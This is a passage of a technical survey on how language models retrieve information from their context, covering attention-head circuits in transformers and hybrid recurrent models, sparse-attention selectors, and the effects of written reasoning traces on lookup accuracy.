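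Current designs also let old content fade. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3.5, multiplies S by a factor of at most one before each delta-rule update. Mamba-2, a state-space layer in IBM's Granite 4.0 models, fades old content in a similar way but simply adds the new content. Both model families are hybrids that also contain ordinary attention layers, which researchers call softmax layers. Qwen3.5 has one softmax layer after every three linear layers, while the Granite hybrids studied below have four softmax layers out of 40 layers in total.

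### Gather and Aggregate heads

Purely recurrent models do worse than transformers at copying and recall. They also tend to do worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced much of the MMLU gap to retrieval. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must know the answer and also find the letter next to it in the prompt.

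Llama-3.1-8B retrieves the answer to a multiple-choice question in two steps. A Gather head in layer 16 attends from the line break after each option to that option's tokens, condensing them into one vector. An Aggregate head in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks, with the most weight on the one after the correct option.

To test how much depends on these heads, Bick and colleagues removed all layers after 17 and all heads in layers 16 and 17 except these two. The pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU, although it averaged only 39% on six knowledge benchmarks. Removing either of the two remaining heads reduced its MMLU score to about 25%, which is chance. In the complete model, other heads can partly compensate for the loss of one. Its accuracy at looking up a value among 20 pairs fell from 86% to 76% without the Gather head and to 62% without the Aggregate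 head.

Recurrent models used the same two steps. Their layers have no softmax weights, but the update rule implies a weight for each earlier token, and researchers can plot these weights like an attention pattern. The patterns were smoother than those of softmax attention, with some weight spread to neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama needed one Aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

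In hybrid models, the attention layers perform the aggregation. Bick and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the context in nine of Zamba2-7B's attention heads, without changing the recurrent layers. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

They also built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and two heads in that layer accounted for the whole gain. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. The paper concludes that the gap lies in a few heads rather than the whole model, but these two heads closed only half of it. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the layers were never trained together. MMLU questions are also short,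 so the experiment tests how precisely recurrent layers can look something up more than how long they can remember it.

### The Encode–Address circuit

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that even if softmax layers do the lookup in a hybrid, the recurrent layers determine what they look for. Each prompt in the study lists eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", asks for the value of one key and begins the answer, so the next token should be the value.

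Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, in eight groups of three linear layers and one softmax layer. The proposed circuit has three steps:

1. Layers 0 to 2, the Encode block, put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use.
2. Layers 16 to 18, the Address block, hold the queried key in their recurrent state and write it into the residual stream at the last token.
3. Softmax layer 19, the reader, forms its query from that information, matches it with the dictionary and retrieves the value.

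The first evidence comes from cutting the model off after a given layer and sending the result straight to the output. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until the cut-off model included layer 19, then jumped 67% of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. Scores on knowledge benchmarks rose gradually.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the linear blocks by ablation ("removal") and activation patching ("transplanting"). They removed a block's linear-attention output at every position, but transplanted it only at the last token. Each transplant was between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and it succeeded if the model answered the other prompt's question.

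| Block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the right entry after removal | Transplant success |
|---|---|---|---|
| none changed | 1.00 | 0.83 | not applicable |
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

In two other prompt formats, transplanting the Address block succeeded in 97% and 98% of cases. Removing the block left accuracy at 100% in one format and 76% in the other.

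The Address block can therefore determine the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without it. When the block is removed, layer 19 no longer finds the right entry, but softmax layers 23 and 27 do. Later linear layers carry a weaker signal of the queried key, which is enough when no other signal conflicts with it. A transplant adds a strong signal for a different key, which outweighs the weaker one, and all three softmax layers then retrieve the entry for that different key. Removal experiments alone might have made the block seem unimportant.

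The Address block mainly shapes the reader's query. When the researchers recomputed the reader's attention with a query from a run without the block, the right entry ranked first in only about half of the prompts, but it still ranked first in every prompt when they took only the attention keys from that run. Copying only the block's recurrent state just before the last token also redirected the answer in 99% of cases, whereas copying the block's input at the last token never did. The dictionary key was therefore already in the recurrent state. Holding one recently mentioned key is much easier for a fixed-size matrix than storing a whole dictionary, which may be why the model learns this division of work.

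The evidence that the Encode block is part of a retrieval circuit is weaker, because removing it also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model had broken down generally. Replacing the block with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored retrieval to 1.00, so the block doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task.

### Transfer between models and the effect of scale

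Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 have different developers and different recurrent layers, but Zeng and colleagues were able to use one family's Address block in the other by fitting linear maps between the models' internal states. They did not change either model's weights.

| Address block moved | Accuracy with no block | With a linear map instead | With the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
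| Granite 4.0 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

For the last row, the researchers cut Qwen off after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate, which limited even the intact model to 0.75. The transfer probably worked poorly because Granite 4.0 7B splits the task between two blocks with a softmax layer in between. The linear-map column shows that the fitted maps don't solve the task on their own. However, the dictionaries draw their keys from only 22 words, which makes transfer easier than it would be with arbitrary text.

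In the Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three softmax layers. Removing that block leaves accuracy, averaged over the three prompt formats, at 0.06 in the 0.8-billion model and 0.92 in the 9-billion one, so larger models have more backup. Above that size, no single block can redirect the answer. In the 27-billion model, Zeng and colleagues had to transplant five blocks together, which redirected the answer in 98% of cases. Removing all five left accuracy at 1.00. But removing the Address blocks reduced accuracy to 0.34 in a 35-billion model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so backup doesn't depend on total size alone.

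An eight-entry dictionary leaves out most of what makes long contexts hard. The prompts are short, every key and value is a single token, and the queried key appears again just before the answer. The researchers also ran Qwen without a reasoning trace. In a long trace, a model may have to determine what to look up, then hold a longer description of it to distinguish it from hundreds of similar entries. The experiments don't show whether the recurrent state could carry an address precise enough to pick out the right entry in that setting.

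### Choosing full attention head by head

Most hybrid models alternate whole layers of different types, although heads within a layer can function very differently. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) measured how much each head in a pretrained model contributed to the correct answer in a long-context retrieval task. Only a few heads contributed much, mostly in deeper layers, and many others in the same layers were almost inactive.

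HydraHead keeps full attention only in the heads that activation patching identifies as critical for retrieval, and uses linear attention in the rest. The outputs of the two kinds of head differ in magnitude, so the model rescales them before combining them. Tan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B in three stages. They first trained each layer to match the original layer, then trained the whole model to imitate the original model, and finally trained the converted model on long texts. With full attention in one of every eight heads, it matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with full attention in one of every four layers.

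In a separate run with 15 billion training tokens, HydraHead's needle-test score at 512,000 tokens was over 69% better than the original model's. Its score was close to that of Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid built for contexts of 256,000 tokens. This is some evidence that head-level interpretability can guide design. But the linear heads may matter for retrieval too, since the linear layers in Qwen3.5 help build the query.

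### Sparse attention with and without training

A sparse attention method needs a rule for choosing which earlier tokens to attend to. Training-free methods add such a rule to a model that was trained with full attention. Nawrot and colleagues tested six of them on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and contexts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. With the same amount of compute, a larger model with sparse attention often did better than a smaller one with full attention, and models tolerated dropping a larger share of the tokens when inputs were longer. During prompt processing, however, no method worked well on every task.

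How much a head loses depends on the attention it gave to the tokens that the rule drops. If their weights sum to δ, Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SSA*, prove that

‖full output − sparse output‖ ≤ δ × (length of the longest dropped value + length of the sparse output)

So dropping thousands of tokens does little harm if together they received 1% of the attention, but dropping one token that received half the attention can change the output completely.

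Small errors may also add up over a long trace. *SAS* (2026) reports that Quest, a training-free method that Nawrot and colleagues found relatively robust, solved no problems from the AIME mathematics competition with a budget of 2,048. Applying sparse attention to a hybrid is also risky, since few of its layers can retrieve information from the context. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B lost the most performance on retrieval among several keys, at contexts of 256,000 tokens or more.

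Trained methods learn the selection. The most widely used is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which adds a small scoring network, the lightning indexer, to each attention layer. With t for the current token and s for an earlier one, the report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the index score as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · max(0, qⱼ(t)·k(s))

Each indexer head j has its own query and weight wⱼ, but all indexer heads share one short key per token. The layer's attention heads then attend only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is under 2% of a 128,000-token context.

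*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how developers train the indexer. First they freeze the rest of the model and train the indexer to predict how much full attention each token receives, summed over all heads in the layer. Then they turn on token selection and train everything together. Because the target is a sum, a token that matters to only one head adds little to it, so an indexer could match the target well and still drop a token that a retrieval head needs.

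The indexer still scores every earlier token. Zan and colleagues found that it took 26% of a layer's attention time at 4,000 tokens and 90% at a million.

Several current open models use trained selection. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 as using DeepSeek's method, and LongCat-2.0 uses a modified form of it. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers in which an indexer selects 512 entries and 20 layers that read a cache compressed by a factor of 128. MiniCPM4.1 selects whole blocks of tokens instead of individual tokens.

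### What selectors miss

Selecting blocks takes less compute than scoring every token, but it can miss the token that matters. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Lost in a Few Heads* with a needle task in which every line pairs one random identifier with another, so the wrong lines look like the right one. At 64,000 tokens, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 97.1% with full attention and 54.1% with its block selector.

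When Zhang and Chen chose the same number of blocks by true attention weight, accuracy returned to 97.5%. The earlier drop therefore came from the selector ranking the right block too low, not from the number of blocks.

Most of the loss came from 3 of the model's 64 key-value heads (shared sets of keys and values). Giving full attention to only these three also raised accuracy to 97.5%, while giving it to the other 61 raised accuracy to just 61.8%. Zhang and Chen call the three "blind heads" because their selector doesn't pick the block containing the needle, even though they attend strongly to the needle whenever that block is available.

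This happens because the selector scores a block by averaging its keys in windows of 32 tokens. If one token, the needle, scores Δ above its neighbours, it raises the average by only Δ/32, so a competing block in which every token scores 1 higher than those neighbours wins unless Δ is above 32. True attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so for blocks of 64 tokens the needle's block already has more weight when Δ is above 1 + ln 64, or about 5.2. The selector therefore misses any needle with Δ between 5.2 and 32.

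Other block selectors fail similarly, although the number of heads involved varies. The next table gives accuracy in percent, and the MoBA row uses an easier test with a single needle.

| Model and selector | Heads given full attention | Selector alone | With those heads fixed | Full attention everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, SeerAttention-R | 22 of 384 | 17.9 | 79.1 | 85.6 |
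| NSA-8B, NSA | 4 of 64 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 94.4 |

The problem occurs in R1-Distill, a reasoning model, and not only in models that answer directly. The usual retrieval score was poor at identifying the heads that needed fixing, because it was higher for heads whose selectors already found the needle.

The losses were smaller on more realistic text. In a test of finding one of several similar passages in a long conversation, SeerAttention-R reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 36.0 to 29.2, and restoring full attention in the 18 heads raised it to 33.2. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 35.2 to 32.7, and restoring full attention in the selected heads didn't help. In InfLLM-V2-8B, a related model with the same three blind heads, using full attention in those heads reduced accuracy at finding the most common words in a text from 45.5% to 33.9%.

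Selectors that score tokens individually don't average across them, and Zhang and Chen found no such loss in these selectors. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 100% with its indexer at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. However, scores this close to the maximum can't reveal small losses, and answering each question requires only one line of the text.

A fixed budget for the number of tokens a model can read is more likely to cause problems when the amount of relevant material varies. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) reports that, with a fixed budget, errors rose sharply as a list got longer. Keeping all the relevant tokens removed the problem. During long reasoning, attention also spread over more tokens when the model backtracked, planned or moved between thoughts, so a budget that suits most steps may be too small for these.

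The selector's training objective also affects accuracy. *SAS* uses the same selector design as SeerAttention-R but trains it to improve the model's predictions instead of copying full attention. With Qwen3-4B and a budget of 2,048, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 13 percentage points. With a budget of 4,096, the model scored 71.7%, slightly above its 71.3% with full attention. So the tokens that receive the most attention are not always the ones the answer most depends on.

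### What researchers know about the selectors' internals

Researchers have studied what token-level indexers select much more than how they select it. Zan and colleagues examined one needle prompt of about 6,000 tokens with 78 similar lines. In layer 26, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the right line, compared with an average of 22% per line, and favoured the key and the value. This is an easy test because the indexer selects 2,048 tokens, about a third of the prompt.

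The broader selection patterns resemble those of ordinary attention. In two reasoning examples that *LISA* (2026) presents only as illustrations, an indexer selects mostly recent tokens, punctuation and attention sinks. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), all groups of heads select nearby text and the sink, but they differ in which distant text they select.

It is less clear how stable the choices are. In *Dynamic Sparse Attention*, Levy (2026) trained small indexers for four Llama 3 models and found that 55% of the selected tokens changed from one step to the next, and only 36% were the same as in the previous layer. The texts were short, at 500 to 1,500 tokens, and the indexers selected at most 256 tokens at a time. Zan and colleagues nevertheless let pairs of layers share one selection with little loss, after training the indexer to serve both.

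Their needle example suggests how both results can be true. The selected tokens included only 56% to 66% of the 2,048 with the most attention, yet they received 95% to 98% of the total attention. Two selections can share the few tokens that receive most of the attention even if they differ in many that receive little. Sharing a selection across layers does miss some attention. On DeepSeek-V3.2 at 128,000 tokens, *LatentIndex* (2026), which lets each layer make its own selection, captured 3.3 percentage points more of the heads' attention than *IndexCache* (2026), which reuses selections across layers.

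No published study appears to have determined what the individual heads of a token-level indexer respond to. *MISA* (2026) comes closest to a causal test. It uses only 8 of the 64 indexer heads in DeepSeek-V3.2 for each query, and needle-in-a-haystack accuracy stays nearly perfect up to 128,000 tokens. Most of the heads are therefore unnecessary for any one simple lookup, but the result doesn't show whether they specialise or duplicate one another. Ablating them one at a time on harder tasks could help settle this, as could patching their scores between prompts about different facts.

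## How written reasoning helps and harms retrieval from the prompt

Most of the retrieval experiments so far end as soon as the model begins its answer. Writing a reasoning trace first can help retrieval by letting the model search the prompt again at every step with a new query, but it can also harm retrieval by adding text that competes with the prompt for attention. Two studies from 2026 found large effects in opposite directions, and both included Qwen3-8B.

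### Counting records in a long passage

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, by Shan, Hu and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how written reasoning helps retrieval. The researchers inserted up to 20 short records, each giving a city and its audit score, into essays on other subjects and asked models to count the records. They compared two modes, answering immediately and writing a reasoning trace first. Ten of the 12 comparisons used the same weights for both modes, and the other two paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family.

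In passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, writing a reasoning trace raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 45.3% to 96.5%. Without a trace, large counts were hard even in short passages. At 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across the 12 comparisons was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20.

The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens.

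### Broad retrieval without a trace

When the model has to answer at once, some heads spread their attention over many records at the position just before the number. With N for the number of records, M for the total attention a head gives to them, and pⱼ for record j's share of that total:

broad retrieval score = (M / N) · exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

The exponential is the number of records the head effectively attends to. Suppose there are four records and M is 0.4. If each record receives 0.1, the exponential is 4 and the score is 0.4. If one record receives all 0.4, the exponential is 1 and the score is 0.1. The highest-scoring heads, 32 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, effectively covered about 80% of the records.

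Shan and colleagues describe the process in three steps. In early layers, each record's tokens pick up information about the count. In the middle layers, the broad heads collect this information at the answer position, and later layers turn it into a number. Ablating the broad heads at that position changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers.

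For the last step, the researchers copied the state at the answer position from one prompt to another. Copying it in the final layer produced the other prompt's count in 95.8% of cases in Qwen and in all cases in Gemma. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the final layer's state goes almost directly to the output.

The information that the broad heads collect is noisy. The researchers trained a simple probe that averages the internal states for each running count of records and assigns a new state to the nearest average. It identified the correct count from the state at the end of a record 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, compared with 10% by chance. At the answer position, the states for neighbouring totals also became harder to tell apart as the totals rose. The ratio of noise to the distance between neighbouring averages was about eight times greater at the top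 of the range from 1 to 10 than at the bottom, mainly because the averages moved closer together.

Steering the last record's states by adding a vector that predicts the running count did not reliably raise or lower the answer, so the model may not use that vector's direction.

### Targeted retrieval with a trace

A model that writes a trace usually lists the records one by one. Just before each item, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the prompt. With qₖ for the position before item k, Sₖ for the tokens of the matching record, and a(q, s) for the attention weight from position q to token s:

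targeted retrieval score = Σₛ∈Sₖ a(qₖ, s)

At three successive steps, one Qwen head gave the next record 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention it gave to all records. Each step is therefore close to an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack search, except that the reasoning trace has to indicate which record to find next.

To test whether these heads matter, the researchers ablated 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole context. The table shows by how many percentage points the failure rate rose.

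| Outcome and ablated heads | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| wrong next record, targeted heads | 60 | 80 |
| wrong next record, random heads | 10 | 6.7 |
| wrong final count, targeted heads | 100 | 100 |
| wrong final count, random heads | 36.7 | 56.7 |

Whether the model finds the next record is a more specific measure of the ablation's effect on retrieval than whether it reaches the right total, because the ablation continued for the rest of the output and could disrupt the count in other ways. Each model had only ten test prompts, so the percentages are rough. Qwen seems to have many backup heads, since it still found the next record at least nine times in ten with 64 heads ablated, although it never reached the right total. In Gemma, ablating a single head in layer 30 reduced success at finding the next record to one in ten.

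### The evidence for an internal counter

A model that lists records also has to keep track of its position in the list. Shan and colleagues tested for an internal counter using traces without numbering. For example, after the model listed the fifth record, they overwrote its internal states for that item with its states for the sixth and let it continue. If the states record progress, the model should skip the sixth record and write the seventh.

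Qwen made this skip in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers reinserted the item's own states as a control, the skip occurred in no Qwen trials and two Gemma trials. The following record was also correct, without another patch, in all 24 successful Qwen trials and 20 of the 21 successful Gemma trials. The paper calls the patched states counter states.

This is good evidence that the states guide the next lookup, but weaker evidence that the model keeps a counter. The patch transfers everything the model holds about an item, including the city's name, so a model without a counter could find that city in the prompt and move on to the next record. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch carries both content and progress.

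Patching in the other direction gave less consistent results. In 29 of 30 trials, states from an earlier item made Qwen repeat a record it had already listed, but it then continued in order in only 5 of those 29. Gemma repeated a record in 22 trials and continued in order in 18 of them. The paper suggests that an obvious repetition may prompt Qwen to recheck or restart its list, but does not test this.

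Once the list is complete, the model relies little on the prompt. When the researchers kept a finished trace in place and set the internal states at the prompt's records to zero, accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Zeroing the states at the trace instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. The trace therefore works as the external memory that theories of written reasoning describe, at least for this task.

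The trace also makes the running count easier to read from the model's internal states. In Qwen, the probe identified the count 98% of the time from the end of a trace item, compared with 46% from the end of a record in the prompt. But this comparison uses only ten-record prompts for which Qwen wrote a correct, numbered list, and the visible numbers could account for some of the difference. Across all the traces the researchers could parse, the probe was right 59% of the time in Qwen and 72% in Gemma.

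The benefit seems to come from listing the records, which a model can do without a special reasoning mode. Shan and colleagues switched that mode off and told the models to list the records as unnumbered bullets and then give the total. Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 prompts, and Gemma for 229. They also trained two small transformers from scratch to count characters. The one that learned to list the characters first reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted heads, while the one that answered directly reached 21% and developed broad heads. Each transformer was trained only once.

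### Iteration heads in small models

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar circuit in much smaller models. In *Iteration Head*, they trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on tasks that update a running state. One task was parity, in which the model reads a row of zeros and ones and writes, for each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct trace is 1, 1, 0, 1.

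Suppose the model has written the first two states and now needs the third. The four digits occupy positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the second state is at position 7.

1. The first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5, to the current token.
2. The first feed-forward block calculates which digit comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and retrieves the digit 1.
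4. The second feed-forward block combines this digit with the previous state, 1, and produces the new state, 0.

The attention patterns hardly varied with the digits. After training a model to copy its input, Cabannes and colleagues retrained only the second feed-forward block on parity, and the model solved it perfectly. The same attention lookup therefore worked for both tasks, and only the computation in the second feed-forward block had to change.

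An iteration head finds the next item by its position. A large model listing cities could also use the name of the last city it wrote, and the counter experiment leaves this ambiguous. Shan and colleagues have not identified the components that update progress in Qwen or Gemma, so the parallel so far covers only the behaviour of the heads, not the full circuit.

### How small errors add up over many lookups

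A list is correct only if every lookup succeeds. If each one fails independently with probability γ, the chance of listing all N records correctly is

(1 − γ)ᴺ

| Records | Correct lists when γ = 2% | Correct lists when γ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 66% |
| 20 | 67% | 44% |

An increase in γ that would be hard to notice in a test with one needle can therefore cause many failures in a long list. To get all 20 records right 90% of the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.5% per lookup.

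The formula fits the data well with a small allowance for failures unrelated to the number of records. Shan and colleagues left out each record count in turn and predicted its median accuracy, with a typical error of 3.6 points. They estimated γ from final answers rather than measuring failed lookups directly. The formula also doesn't specify how γ changes with the length of the passage. When they assumed that γ increases linearly and fitted the increase to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, the predictions for Qwen3-32B at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens were off by 44 points.

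In very long prompts, a reasoning trace can make even a simple task harder. When a passage of 100,000 tokens contained a single record, Qwen3-32B counted correctly in 22 of 30 cases without a trace and 14 of 30 with one. In 12 of the 16 failures with a trace, the trace reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself. The researchers ran the model without YaRN, a context extension method, so part of the problem may come from positions the model rarely or never saw in training.

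### Why the benefit can fade in long contexts

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, found a similar loss of benefit when models had to find a single error. They inserted one bug into a code repository, or one error into a log of bank transactions, then added more surrounding text without changing the bug or error. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning helped when the context was short. As the context grew, accuracy with reasoning fell towards accuracy without it.

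They offer a proof of one limit on what extra writing can do. Let a be the weight that a head gives to the relevant token while the model writes some later token, and v* the relevant token's value. In any direction u, the head's output satisfies

u · output ≤ a(u · v*) + (1 − a) · max(u · vⱼ)

where the maximum is over all the other tokens. If a is 0.02, the head's output at that position contains only 2% of the relevant value. Writing hundreds more tokens with the same low weight does not bring the fact any closer, because none of them contains much of it.

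The proof still allows targeted retrieval, because a written step can change the next query and so raise a. A model listing records in order has a good clue to the next record in the one it just listed, but a model looking for an unknown bug has no such clue until it has found something suspicious. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, although neither tested it.

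Bansal and colleagues also provide evidence that queries are a weak point. They kept a prompt's stored keys and values fixed and briefly trained only the matrices that produce queries, using random sections of that prompt. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on parts of one long-context benchmark and 14.1 on parts of another. The stored keys and values must therefore have held useful information that the model's ordinary queries did not retrieve.

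### Lookup before and after reasoning

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026), which tested models on a dictionary that paired numbers with random strings, in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the prompt named the number to look up. In the other, the model had to solve a mathematics problem to get the number. All the models did worse on the second task, even though they usually solved the problem. The researchers call this effect "lost in thought".

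A follow-up experiment tested whether the models had lost track of the number or of the dictionary's format. The researchers took traces with the right mathematical answer and stopped each one where the model began its lookup. They inserted a short text that restated the number and copied the start of the correct entry, such as "2880,", so the model only had to add the string that followed.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last column shows how many more reasoning tokens the model wrote in the reasoning task than in the direct one.

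| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | With number and prefix supplied | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 1,264 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | −1,973 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 828 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 393 |

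Even with the right number and prefix, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct string only 40.7% of the time, half as often as in direct lookup. Supplying them made no real difference to Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. In one example, that model listed over 250 numbers from the dictionary and then invented a string. It produced the same wrong string when the researchers supplied the prefix. Much of the failure therefore comes from copying the entry rather than identifying the right one.

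Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the reasoning text interferes with the copying because it contains distractors, which are tokens related in meaning to what the model needs. This is plausible, because a few close matches can take as much attention as thousands of unrelated tokens. But they did not measure attention, ablate any heads or remove the reasoning text to see whether accuracy recovered, so the hypothesis remains untested inside the model.

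The last column of the table counts against a simpler explanation based on length. ProLong's accuracy collapsed after only 91 extra tokens. R1-Distill wrote almost 2,000 fewer tokens than in the direct task and still lost nearly half its accuracy. (In its case, only 41% of the traces with a correct solution contained an attempt to look up the string, so some of the loss came from never trying.)

The two tasks also differ in ways unrelated to distraction. In some of the direct prompts, the number comes before the dictionary, so the model can mark the right entry as it reads. In the reasoning task, the model reads every entry before it knows which one matters. The numbers in the reasoning task may also be harder to tell apart. In the paper's examples, they are much closer together than those in the direct prompts, and one dictionary contains both 2,887 and 2,880.

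Comparing Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on the direct task avoids both problems. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 82.2% to 72.9%, a much smaller difference than the gaps between the two tasks. On the task that required mathematics, reasoning raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.4%.

### Copying evidence into the trace

Whitecross and Rahimi's proposed remedy, RecaLLM, makes lookup an explicit step. The model writes one special token to start a quotation and another to end it. Between the two, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the prompt or from the model's earlier output. If the model has quoted "2880" and those characters occur only once, it has to continue with the text that follows them.

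The researchers first trained the models on about 1,600 traces with such quotations, then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples. The reward depended on the answer and on whether the model had quoted the right evidence. Training contexts were at most about 10,000 tokens long. On lookup after reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0% to 97.6% in short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in long ones. Its average on the RULER benchmark, which extends to 128,000 tokens, rose from 81.8 to 92.8.

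To measure the effect of each part of the method, they trained one version without forced copying and another without the reward for quoting the right evidence. Averaged over all context lengths, accuracy on lookup after reasoning was 92.8% with the full method, 72.1% without forced copying and 88.6% without the reward. Forced copying clearly helps, but even without it, when the model could miscopy, accuracy was far higher than before training. A model of this size can therefore still look up information after reasoning, and training can remove much of the weakness.

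These results are weak evidence about the cause, because forced copying prevents a wrong string whether the error came from distractors, a poor query or weak encoding of the dictionary. Forced copying also doesn't remove the reasoning text that supposedly distracts the model. The version without forced copying did better on questions that require facts from several passages (70.2% compared with 62.2%), so forced copying doesn't always help.

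### How both findings can hold

A written reasoning trace raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 50 points when counting records but lowered it by nine in direct dictionary lookup. Model size can't explain this difference, since both results come from the same model, but it may affect how large the harm is. Whitecross and Rahimi tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no comparable figures exist for the much larger models in current use.

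The task seems to matter more. To count without a trace, a model must combine all the records in one step, which it does badly, so separate lookups can help a lot. A dictionary question needs only one lookup, which the model can often do immediately, and a trace adds chances for error. The records also stand out from the surrounding essays, which are on other subjects, whereas every dictionary entry resembles the right one.

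*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested how well 39 models recall the earliest or latest version of a value that a text repeatedly changes. Six reasoning models scored 18.4% higher than the others on the earliest value but had no advantage on the latest. OpenAI's o1 ranked first on one measure and 35th on the other. The models also differ in training, so the comparison can't show that the written reasoning itself was responsible.

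The tasks also differ in when the model retrieves from the prompt. In counting, retrieval begins almost at once, and each retrieved record leads to the next. In the mathematics task, the model writes about something else and returns to the prompt only at the end, when the prompt may have less influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) found that a prompt's effect on generated text fades as that text accumulates, and that adding a constant to the prompt's attention scores removes or reverses the fading. This is causal evidence that generated text can dilute attention to the prompt in general, but a few hundred generated tokens in a context of thousands should dilute it only slightly unless they match the query unusually well.

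*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compared correct and incorrect reasoning traces for the same prompts, using saliency, an estimate of how strongly one part of a text depends on another. In the early layers, correct traces continued to depend on the question, while incorrect ones depended mostly on what the model had just written. This is a correlation, and making a mistake might itself cause the model to depend less on the question.

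### Whether reasoning and retrieval compete for the same heads

Reasoning might also harm lookup by occupying the retrieval heads that perform it. Written reasoning relies on these heads too. In models that read both images and text, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that masking them lowered accuracy on reasoning benchmarks more when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The paper notes that a longer output also gives the masking more chances to cause errors.

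*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of competition, but it concerns facts stored in a model's weights. The researchers trained reasoning models to memorise a wrong answer to a question, then inserted a hint towards a different wrong answer into the reasoning trace. Some final answers matched the memorised answer and others matched the hint. Models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's traces were misled by both kinds of interference more often than models trained by reinforcement learning.

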